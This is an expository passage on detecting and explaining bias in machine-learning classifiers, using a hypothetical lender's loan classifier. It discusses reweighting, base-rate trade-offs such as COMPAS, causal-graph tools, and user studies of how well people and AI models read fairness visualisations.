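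Ghai and Mueller (2022) recall a well-known case from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in *D-BIAS*, a paper about a tool for finding and reducing bias in data. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. When researchers accounted for this, they found a small bias in favour of women.

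### Why the split does not clear the classifier

The table shows that the classifier treats people with the same tenure alike, but that doesn't make it fair, because any classifier that ignores the group would pass a strict enough version of this test. The lender's formula gives the same score to any two people with the same income, debt and tenure, so if the analyst split the good payers finely enough by all three, the refusal rates of A and B would match in every cell, whatever the weights. The lender could even refuse people for something irrelevant that happens to be common in B, such as owning a prepaid phone, and the rates would still match once she split by that too. The split shows which input accounts for the gap, but not whether the classifier should use that input.

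Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A badly fitted model can pass a comparison of people with the same inputs, because it may be equally bad for both groups. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a gap that better training would remove, such as one caused by having few people like those in B in the training data, from a gap that would remain with the best possible model.

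Tenure may also be a proxy for the group. Half of the good payers with short tenure are in B, compared with one in seven of those with long tenure, so a penalty for short tenure affects B disproportionately. Removing the group column does not prevent this. Ghai and Mueller give the example of postcodes that reveal race.

The analyst should next check whether tenure predicts repayment at all, because the figures she already has suggest it may not. If short tenure lowered the repayment rate equally in both groups, B would have a lower repayment rate than A, because more of its applicants have short tenure. But 60% of each group would repay. So either tenure on its own doesn't predict repayment, or it is related to repayment differently in A and B. Tenure might still help predict repayment among people with the same income and debt. The lender can test this by fitting the classifier without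 tenure and comparing the errors.

She also doesn't know yet whether the classifier refuses these people because of their tenure. People who have just started a job may have lower incomes, and that could be what lowers their scores. She can test this with the model by adding five years to the tenure of each of the 72 refused people in B and scoring them again. Every sum z rises by 0.5, and she can count how many of the 72 the classifier would now accept.

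Even if tenure predicts repayment and the classifier refuses people because of it, the lender still has to decide whether it is a fair reason to refuse a loan. The plot would look the same whether people in B have short tenure because local employers refused to hire them until recently or because most of them are in their twenties. The lender may judge these two cases differently, since in the first the classifier passes the effects of that exclusion on to people's loan applications.

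### How a brush changes columns that nobody brushed

Of all 1,200 good payers, 360 (30%) have short tenure. When the analyst selects group B, the share rises to 60%, although she hasn't touched the tenure axis. Brushing one column changes the distribution of every related column among the selected people, including columns she hasn't drawn. If she compares the selected people's scores with everyone else's, the two sets of people differ in much more than their group.

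This is a serious problem in medical records. Borland, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data*, describe Cadence, a program for choosing groups of patients. In a sample of a dozen queries, the average result had about 4,900 patients and 14,000 different kinds of diagnosis and procedure, so users could see only a tiny part of what their filters changed. Cadence measures the shift in each column with the Hellinger distance:

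H = √(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

Here p is the share of cases with a given value in the baseline, which is usually all the cases, q is the share in the selection, and the sum runs over the values. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. For tenure, the shift from 30% to 60% gives a distance of 0.22. The group column goes from 25% B to 100% B, which gives a distance of 0.71. Cadence leaves the filtered column out of its summary, because the user meant to change it, and averages the distances of the other columns.

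The program draws the user's selections as a tree. Each selection is a circle whose colour runs from grey to red as the average distance grows, and each link is coloured by the shift its filter added. In one example, the user started with 1,732 patients who had a pain diagnosis before leaving hospital, then filtered for obesity, which left 227 patients and a red circle. The largest shift outside the obesity codes was in sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, which rose from 29% of the original patients to 59% of the selected ones. Without seeing this shift, a researcher comparing a drug's effects in the two groups might have attributed to obesity a difference that sleep apnea caused.

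One of the three medical experts interviewed by Borland and colleagues asked how much selection bias is too much, a question the researchers left to future work. It is hard to answer partly because small selections differ by chance from the group they are drawn from. If 20 good payers picked at random include eight with short tenure instead of the expected six, the distance is already 0.07.

An average can also hide the one shift that matters. If 99 columns have a distance of 0.05 and one has a distance of 0.5, the average is 0.0545, only slightly more than the 0.05 it would be if all 100 columns had a distance of 0.05. *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting* (Borland, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore raises each distance to the eighth power, averages the results and takes the eighth root. This gives 0.28 with the large shift and 0.05 without it.

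Whether drift is a problem depends on the question. If the analyst wants to know how often the classifier refuses good payers in B, she should leave their tenure as it is, because 60% of them have short tenure. If she wants to know how much being in B changes the refusal rate for people who are otherwise alike, drift is a problem because it mixes the effect of tenure with the effect of being in B.

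### Reweighting one group to match another

For this second purpose, the 2020 version of Cadence reweights the selected people so that chosen columns have the same distribution as in the baseline. Each person's weight is

weight = share of such people in the baseline ÷ share of such people in the selection

The analyst reweights B to match the tenure mix of A's good payers. People with short tenure are 20% of A and 60% of B, so each one in B gets a weight of 1/3. People with long tenure are 80% of A and 40% of B, so each one in B gets a weight of 2. Weighted refusals in B are 72 × 1/3 + 18 × 2 = 60 out of 300, or 20%, so the gap disappears.

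The weighted rate of 20% describes an imaginary group B with the same job histories as group A. The classifier still refused 90 of the real people in group B, so she should report the original rate as well. The new gap of zero is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 5 points in either direction.

The gap can depend on which group's mix she uses for reweighting. Suppose the classifier refused 50% of B's short-tenure good payers instead of 40%. With A's mix, B's rate would be 22% against 20% for A. With B's mix, it would be 36% against 30%. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match each group, then compare the reweighted rate with the group's actual rate. One advantage is that no weight can become extreme, whereas dividing by a small share can give a few people enormous influence.

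They tried this on California census survey records, with one model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the models' inputs, such as age and education, explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, people with the same inputs had different chances of being enrolled depending on their group, and adding group as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

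Only a few columns can be matched at once. Ten columns with two values each define 1,024 types of person, and B has 300 good payers, so most types would be empty. Borland and colleagues warn the user with a "danger score", based on the chi-square statistic, which rises as the selection's mix of people diverges from the baseline's. They set the warning threshold at 50. Reweighting B to A's tenure scores about 171, although the smallest cell has 120 people. One of their examples is a selection of nine people that includes nobody from a type that makes up a tenth of the baseline. It scores almost zero, because chance could easily leave that type out of so small a selection. A selection of 900 people with the same mix scores about 86. A low score may therefore just reflect a small selection, so the analyst also has to check the size of each cell.

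Matching one column to the baseline also changes other columns, sometimes moving them further from it. In the medical example, the user had narrowed the same 1,732 patients to women with nicotine dependence, and the selection contained too many people with lung disease. After the user reweighted for lung disease, the correlation between heart failure and later opioid disorders fell from over 0.2 to about 0.18, and heart failure no longer stood out as a risk factor. The change is modest, and the example doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

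### When base rates force a gap

Sometimes a gap between groups on one measure is unavoidable because the groups are equal on another. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For example, a classifier might have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
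| Truly positive | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled positive | 300 | 180 |
| All labelled positive (precision 60%) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled positive | 200 | 120 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The false negative rate fixes the second row, precision fixes the third, and the false positives are what is left. In general, with a base rate b,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

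If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes errors can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate in both. Equalising the two error rates leaves a gap in precision. With both error rates at 40% in each group, precision would be 60% in the first group and 39% in the second.

This arithmetic explains the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score whose data the FairVis researchers used. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova soon showed that both statements could be true because the base rates differed. The same pattern appeared when Ghai and Mueller trained a random forest on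 about 6,000 of the records without the race column. Its accuracy was almost identical for African-American and Caucasian defendants, but its false negative rates differed by 23 percentage points and its false positive rates by 17.

Neither measure is neutral. Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models which fit each group well tend to give scores that mean the same thing in every group but have unequal error rates when base rates differ. Ordinary training therefore favours Northpointe's kind of fairness even when nobody has chosen it, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

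The lender can't use this defence, because A and B have the same base rate. But equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates, even if every score is exactly right. Suppose each group has 240 applicants. In one group, 150 people score 0.9 and 90 score 0.1, so 135 and 9 of them repay. In the other, 160 score 0.7 and 80 score 0.4, so 112 and 32 repay. Each group therefore has 144 good payers, or 60%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier refuses 6% of the good payers in the first group and 22% in the second. This happens because the inputs distinguish good payers from bad ones less well in the second group, and the remedy is to collect better information about its members.

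### Drawing the causes as a graph

Some tools are meant to show how a gap arises. They draw a causal graph, in which each column is a node and an arrow between two columns means that the first affects the second. The lender's graph might have an arrow from group to tenure and another from tenure to the decision. *Silva*, by Yan, Gu and colleagues, links such a graph to charts of fairness measures. In its worked scenario, an imaginary analyst expects sex to affect reoffending directly, but sees on the graph that it acts through the number of earlier offences. Users can mark columns as sensitive, train models on different sets of columns and compare the measures.

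D-BIAS also lets the user change the graph and generate altered data from it. It draws the first version with the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of columns. The algorithm removes the link between two columns if they are unrelated once it has taken other columns into account, then applies rules to turn the remaining links into arrows. In the lender's data, it would remove the link between group and refusal, because refusal doesn't depend on the group among good payers with the same tenure.

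The directions of the arrows are harder to find. "Group affects tenure, which affects refusal" produces the same statistical patterns as "refusal affects tenure, which affects group", so the algorithm needs other columns or a person to determine the order. On census records, it drew an arrow from marital status to gender, and Ghai and Mueller reversed it by hand. In the COMPAS data, it drew an arrow from age to race because the Caucasian defendants were older on average.

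The algorithm also assumes that no common cause of two columns is missing from the data. The researchers tested it on invented hiring records whose true graph they knew, after leaving out a column for scholastic aptitude. The algorithm wrongly connected test scores with college grades, probably because aptitude influences both. In a lender's file, where the applicant's age or health may be missing, an analyst should expect more errors like this. She can still establish the arrows into the classifier's decision by querying the classifier, so only the arrows between the other columns are in doubt.

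Even a correct graph doesn't settle which causes of a gap are unfair. D-BIAS lists every path from a sensitive column to the outcome and leaves the user to decide which ones are unfair. In the census example, 31% of men and 12% of women earned over $50,000. The researchers deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and weekly hours, but kept the one from hours to income because they considered it socially desirable. The gap in the new data shrank from 19 points to 6, and the accuracy of a model trained on that data fell from 82% to 75%. Another user could have kept the arrow from gender to hours on the grounds that people choose their hours freely. The researchers also showed that a malicious user could widen the gap to 37 points by strengthening two arrows. The tool logs the changes, so other people can at least see who decided what.

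Yan and colleagues caution that methods which judge fairness by paths automatically need strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Their tool, Silva, leaves the judgement to the user, and a study with 30 people gives some support for this. *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) reanalysed the study's records. Participants had to name the socially biased columns in two datasets, using either Silva or AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that recommends corrections. Among those who changed their minds while using either tool, the average number of correct answers was 0.53 with Silva and 0.07 with AI Fairness 360. Silva's average was higher but still poor. One participant was surprised that the fairness measures moved in different directions, although the arithmetic of base rates gives reason to expect this.

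### Causes outside the data

None of these methods can correct a column that was recorded wrongly. The COMPAS label records whether the police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime. Suppose 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. The labels would then give base rates of 15% and 24%. A classifier that predicted arrests perfectly would show no errors in any plot, yet it would flag the second group 1.6 times as often for the same behaviour. A lender has the same problem if one branch records a default after two missed payments and another after four. The analyst has to find out who recorded the label and by what rule.

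Missing outcomes distort the comparison she began with even more. A real lender sees repayment only from the people it accepts, so its files would include the 720 good payers it accepted in A and the 210 it accepted in B, but not the 270 good payers it refused. The false negative rate calculated from these files would be 0% for both groups.

According to Pfohl and colleagues, a well-fitted model learned from selected cases also holds for the cases that weren't selected if, among cases with the same inputs, selection is unrelated to the outcome. A lender that had always followed its formula would meet this condition, but it would have accepted no applicants with low scores, so it would have no data on how they repay. If loan officers sometimes overrode the formula because an applicant seemed trustworthy, the condition would probably fail. To learn how often it refuses people who would have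 repaid, the lender could accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and bear the losses.

The way a sample is selected can create what looks like a real difference between groups. In one of the researchers' simulations, the sample kept 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but half of the positive cases in one group and a quarter in the other. If half of each group were truly positive, positive cases would make up 38% of the first group's sample and 24% of the second's. An analyst with only the sample could easily take these for the true base rates and conclude that they explain the gap in errors.

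Finally, the cause may be something that nobody recorded. Many of B's refused good payers may have paid their rent on time for years, but the application form doesn't ask about rent, so the classifier treats them like people who haven't. Splitting the data by income, debt and tenure wouldn't reveal this, because the refused good payers and the bad payers look the same on all three. The analyst could read the full files of the 72 people in B with short tenure whom the classifier refused, or phone some of them, to find out what the lender should have known.

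## How well people read these displays

An analyst can choose the right columns, brush the right range and allow for chance, and still misread the display. Earlier experiments showed that people misjudge correlations in parallel coordinates plots and often report noise as a finding. Other researchers have tested whether people can name the group that a system treats worst, notice that a classifier is unfair, or describe correctly where it fails. None of them asked participants to brush a parallel coordinates plot, so their results are only indirect evidence about the lender's analyst.

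### Naming the worst-off group

FairAware is a dashboard for people without technical training to check a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested it online with 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. They invented the 10,000 candidates in the data so that they would know the right answers. The system matches people to vacancies by their skills, and the researchers gave both women and candidates aged 54 or over two fewer skills on average.

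For each group, the dashboard shows four fairness measures and an overall score that combines them. One is the impact ratio, the rate at which the system suggests vacancies to the group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. After a tutorial, participants spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. They first chose the attribute they found most important, such as age or gender, and wrote down which of its groups suffered the most bias.

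Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group (60%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 71%). Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually writing "gender" instead of "female". The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four named the wrong group, and most of the others gave answers too vague to count.

The participants also took a test of how well they understood the measures. The median score was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards, and these scores did not predict who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, and successful participants were somewhat younger. The study did not control how long people took, however, so careful people may just work more slowly, in which case giving a hurried person more time would not help much.

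How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26), and more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). Forty people picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. When then asked to explain the measure in their own words, 16 of them scored zero, although the list was still on the screen. The measure is easy to get backwards. A ratio near 1 means that two groups get suggestions at nearly the same rate, yet even Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high ratio indicates unfairness.

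Finding the worst group was easier here than it would be for the lender's analyst. FairAware's home page lists the three groups with the worst overall scores and marks good and bad values in green, orange and red, so participants did not have to search. The planted gaps were also familiar, so a participant could have guessed "women" or "older people" without looking at the dashboard. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard to measure how often that happens. The task also assumed that a bias existed, so the study didn't measure how often people would report one where there is none.

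In another task, closer to the search for causes in the previous section, participants had to find out which other attributes might have influenced the bias. The dashboard had a page for this, with a graph of how the attributes were related, but only ten people used it. Seven called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of those seven had used it for the task.

### How the design of a plot changes trust

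Verheyden and colleagues gave people scores for whole groups. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, instead used plots that explain single decisions. Most of their 818 participants were beginners in machine learning or had no experience of it. Each person saw seven decisions by a classifier that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend for or against a loan. In a test set, the classifier recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

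The researchers compared six existing kinds of plot, and each participant saw only one. LIME, ELI5 and the two SHAP plots show how far each input pushed the score up or down. Anchors gives a rule under which the decision would stay the same. The sixth is the single-feature profile, a curve that analysts can use to find where a decision changes. Participants had to say what the classifier would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards approval or refusal. They also rated how biased the classifier seemed and how much they trusted it.

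| Plot | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Single-feature profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The three columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column. People who saw profiles noticed the least bias and trusted the classifier most, although they were among those who understood it least. Across all six plots, people who understood the classifier better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). In the researchers' analysis, perceived bias accounts for nearly all of this link. The classifier did favour men, so lower trust in it was justified.

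The comprehension score is unfair to profiles because two of its three questions are about which input matters most. LIME, ELI5 and SHAP display this directly, but Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that profiles are not meant to show it. A low score doesn't mean that people would struggle to read from a profile how much debt an applicant can have before the lender refuses her.

Three follow-up experiments tested cause and effect by changing one thing at a time. The researchers give the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

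- In one experiment, the profiles displayed the size and direction of each input's effect when the user moved the mouse over them. Comprehension rose by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26.
- In another, the design stayed the same but half of the participants saw a classifier that the researchers had trained to recommend loans at similar rates to men and women and to older and younger people. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 and trust rose by 0.44.
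- The last experiment kept the unfair classifier and changed only the design. One version had no axes, and the other added a profile for each input when the user moved the mouse over it. People who saw the more complicated version perceived less bias (0.27) and trusted the classifier more (0.20), although they understood it almost equally well.

A d of 0.27 is a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random viewer of the complicated version would perceive less bias than a random viewer of the simple one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the design made no difference. But a lender could get this effect by redesigning a plot without fixing an unfair classifier. A manager's impression of fairness from an analyst's plots is therefore weak evidence, and the analyst should also give the manager the error rates.

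Perceived bias also depends partly on things other than how the classifier treats groups. Some participants called even the fairer classifier discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. People trusted the classifier much more when they expected it to give them a loan. Bias against women is also well known, so seeing sex among the inputs may have prompted people to look for it. The experiments don't show whether people would notice a gap they were not expecting, such as one that affects applicants with short tenure. People also can't determine a group's false negative rate from seven decisions.

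People can also read more into a plot than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four kinds of explanation of a simple classifier. For each one, participants judged a statement that the explanation supported and another about something it left out. They best understood lists of important inputs and pictures of the decision surface, which resemble the slices used to trace a boundary. But they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from these two kinds, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

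Xuan and colleagues warn that people may make this mistake when shown the smallest change that would alter a decision. The refused applicant from the first section would have succeeded with lower debts or with more years in her job. Neither change shows whether debt or time in a job matters more to the classifier across all applicants, but a reader could easily think otherwise.

### Describing where a model fails

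Johnson and colleagues studied how people look at a cluster of errors and describe what the cases have in common. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and selected five objects, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, collected groups of similar photographs on which the model often failed. For comparison, the researchers also made groups of randomly chosen errors.

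Researchers showed 15 computer science students 20 photographs from each group, with red borders around the ones the model had got wrong. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". To check a description, the researchers looked for photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as right if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the descriptions.

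Of those 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were right. The share was 35% for the random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong.

The students also marked which of the 20 photographs matched their description. Descriptions that matched at least 15 photographs were no more reliable, with 60% right compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two programs.

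The reason is probably that the programs look for errors. Suppose the model misses 30% of all broccoli photographs, including 30 of the 100 that show broccoli on pizza. A program that gathers similar errors might show 18 of those 30 misses and two photographs that the model got right. "Broccoli on pizza" would describe all 20, and the model would appear to fail on 90% of such photographs, although pizza makes no difference. The lender's analyst would make the same mistake if she brushed the errors and treated a group's share of them as that group's error rate.

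People also disagreed about the same group. Three students saw each of the 40 groups from the two programs. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and for 30% they wrote three different ones. A second reader is useful because a disagreement gives the analyst more than one possible description to test.

The students could not test their ideas while they worked. They saw a fixed grid of 20 photographs, and several said they would have liked to see more. The lender's analyst can test her ideas because her columns already have names. She can turn a description into a set of ranges, brush them and see at once how the classifier treats everyone in those ranges. She would still need the confirmation sample.

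### What experienced readers miss

The students knew machine learning but not the data, and few of Verheyden's or Kaufman's participants were specialists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a set of census records, a classifier that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, a tool that plotted how each input affected the predictions, and a printed tutorial. The researchers had altered the records to introduce faults that data scientists meet in their daily work, and they asked the participants about each altered column.

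| Fault in the data | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Federal employees split between three labels that mean the same | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

The participants noticed faults 11 times out of a possible 44. Seven of the 11 people missed the change to age, even though it made the predictions spike at exactly 38 and the researchers asked directly how age was related to income. They did much better when the question pointed to the problem. Ten saw a difficulty when the researchers asked whether a classifier trained on records from 1994 would work on current data.

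The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants were inclined to deploy a classifier even after noticing something suspicious about it, or when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so. Some participants trusted the tools simply because they were publicly available. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests that practitioners can avoid such misuse if they understand how a tool works and reason slowly about its output.

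Finding a fault in the data is a different task from finding a badly treated group, and 11 people is a small sample. But an analyst would see a spike at one value while sliding a brush along an axis. If most professionals accept a spike as a fact about 38-year-olds, the lender's analyst could also mistake a data-entry error for the classifier's behaviour. She could check the raw records at that value.

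Experience may also matter less for reading charts than for judging classifiers. In *Beyond Literacy*, Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026) asked 1,083 people 32 questions about eight charts and tried to predict who would get each question right. A prediction based only on how difficult other people had found the question was about as accurate as one that also used the person's age, profession, experience with charts and earlier answers. This suggests that the lender would gain more from an easier plot than from a more experienced reader. The evidence is limited, since people only had to name the chart in a quarter of the questions and read a value from it in another quarter, and they rated their own experience.

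### What the papers that introduce tools measure

Papers that introduce a new tool usually report more positive results than this, largely because they rely on users' opinions of it. A recent example is *XALIGN*, a tool that shows the rules inside a random forest next to the results of three methods that score how much each input matters, so that users can see where these disagree. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) interviewed two visualisation experts and one weather-data expert, each in a single session. All three agreed that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. But two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction.

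The researchers reasonably describe these interviews as initial feedback. Several of the brushing tools described earlier, including selective angular brushing and smart brushing, have similar support.

Opinions like these can differ widely from performance. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, measured both. Their tool lets a user type in a conclusion about a plot, then marks the relevant parts of the plot or draws a second one that suits the claim better. For example, one user concluded from a scatterplot that blood pressure raised the predicted severity of diabetes in most patients. A second plot, which was wider where there were more patients, showed the opposite.

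Of the 25 people who tried the tool online, 84% called the additions "very helpful". When people had at first missed that a conclusion was wrong, the additions helped them see it 56% of the time. This is a real benefit, but it's less impressive than the ratings suggest.

FairAware's users showed the same mismatch. Twenty-eight of them named the page of explanations as one of the most helpful parts, more than named any other part. On the test of understanding, those 28 averaged 45.0% and everyone else averaged 45.3%.

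Kaufman and colleagues cite a finding that only 22% of tools for explaining AI systems come with a user study that measures comprehension. Johnson and colleagues found that in many papers on programs that group a model's errors, the researchers themselves described the groups and never checked whether the model really failed on them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues more broadly that an attractive picture makes it easy to accept an untested intuition, and that researchers who inspect examples by eye may pick the ones that fit, even unintentionally.

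Small studies are still useful for finding faults in a design. When Verheyden and colleagues tried FairAware with five people before their main study, some of them overlooked the warnings that a group was too small to judge, so the researchers hid the results for small groups. But to show that a tool helps people find the right group more often, a study needs known answers and a comparison group. The experiment that compared Silva with IBM's toolkit had both, which makes its finding more convincing than a high rating.

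### AI systems as readers

An analyst might also give the plot to an AI system that accepts images. Poonam, Kniesel and colleagues (2026) report in *PaCoNet* that such systems struggle to extract data from parallel coordinates plots. They tested two OpenAI models and two Google models on images of plots of synthetic data, cut into strips between neighbouring axes. They asked each model for the coordinates of the lines in a strip, then compared the number of lines it returned with the true number.

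| Reader | Error in the number of lines |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.61 |
| PaCoNet | 0.37 |

Lower figures are better. They are probably errors expressed as shares of the true number of lines, since an error of less than one line would be an excellent result for a crowded plot. The researchers' own program, PaCoNet, separates the lines by colour, repairs the gaps where other lines covered them, and then detects each line with a neural network.

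The comparison favours PaCoNet because the researchers had trained it on thousands of similar pictures, while the general models had only a prompt. Counting lines also differs from reading values. A model could count the lines correctly and still put them all in the wrong places, and PaCoNet doesn't convert its lines into numbers on the axes. So the test shows that these four models were poor at counting lines, but not how well they would answer a question such as "Do applicants with high debts get low scores?"

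Each company's newer model did better than its older one, by a wide margin for OpenAI and a narrow one for Google. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures probably understate what an analyst could get from a current model.

The lender's analyst has little reason to rely on this ability, because she has the data. She can give an AI system the table and ask it to calculate the false negative rate for each group, which avoids the problems of overlapping lines and axis scales. Reading the picture matters when the data isn't available, for example when the plot is in a published report or on a colleague's slide. If that plot has no legend, an AI system can't tell what the colours stand for, just as the manager who received the plot titled "Loan classifier" couldn't.
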